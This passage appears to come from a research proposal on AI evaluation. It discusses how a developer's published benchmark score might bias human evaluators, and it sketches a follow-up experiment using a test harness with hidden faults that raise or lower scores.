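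The researchers would also have to choose real ten-task samples with four and six successes, and explain afterwards that they had selected them. Some evaluators might recognise the model from its writing and remember its published scores. Reading transcripts for an afternoon also differs from running a benchmark for weeks, where the developer's figure could also affect which faults an evaluator looks for. A second experiment could measure that effect by giving evaluators a harness with hidden faults, some that raise the score and some that lower it, and recording which ones they find after seeing a high figure, a low figure or none.
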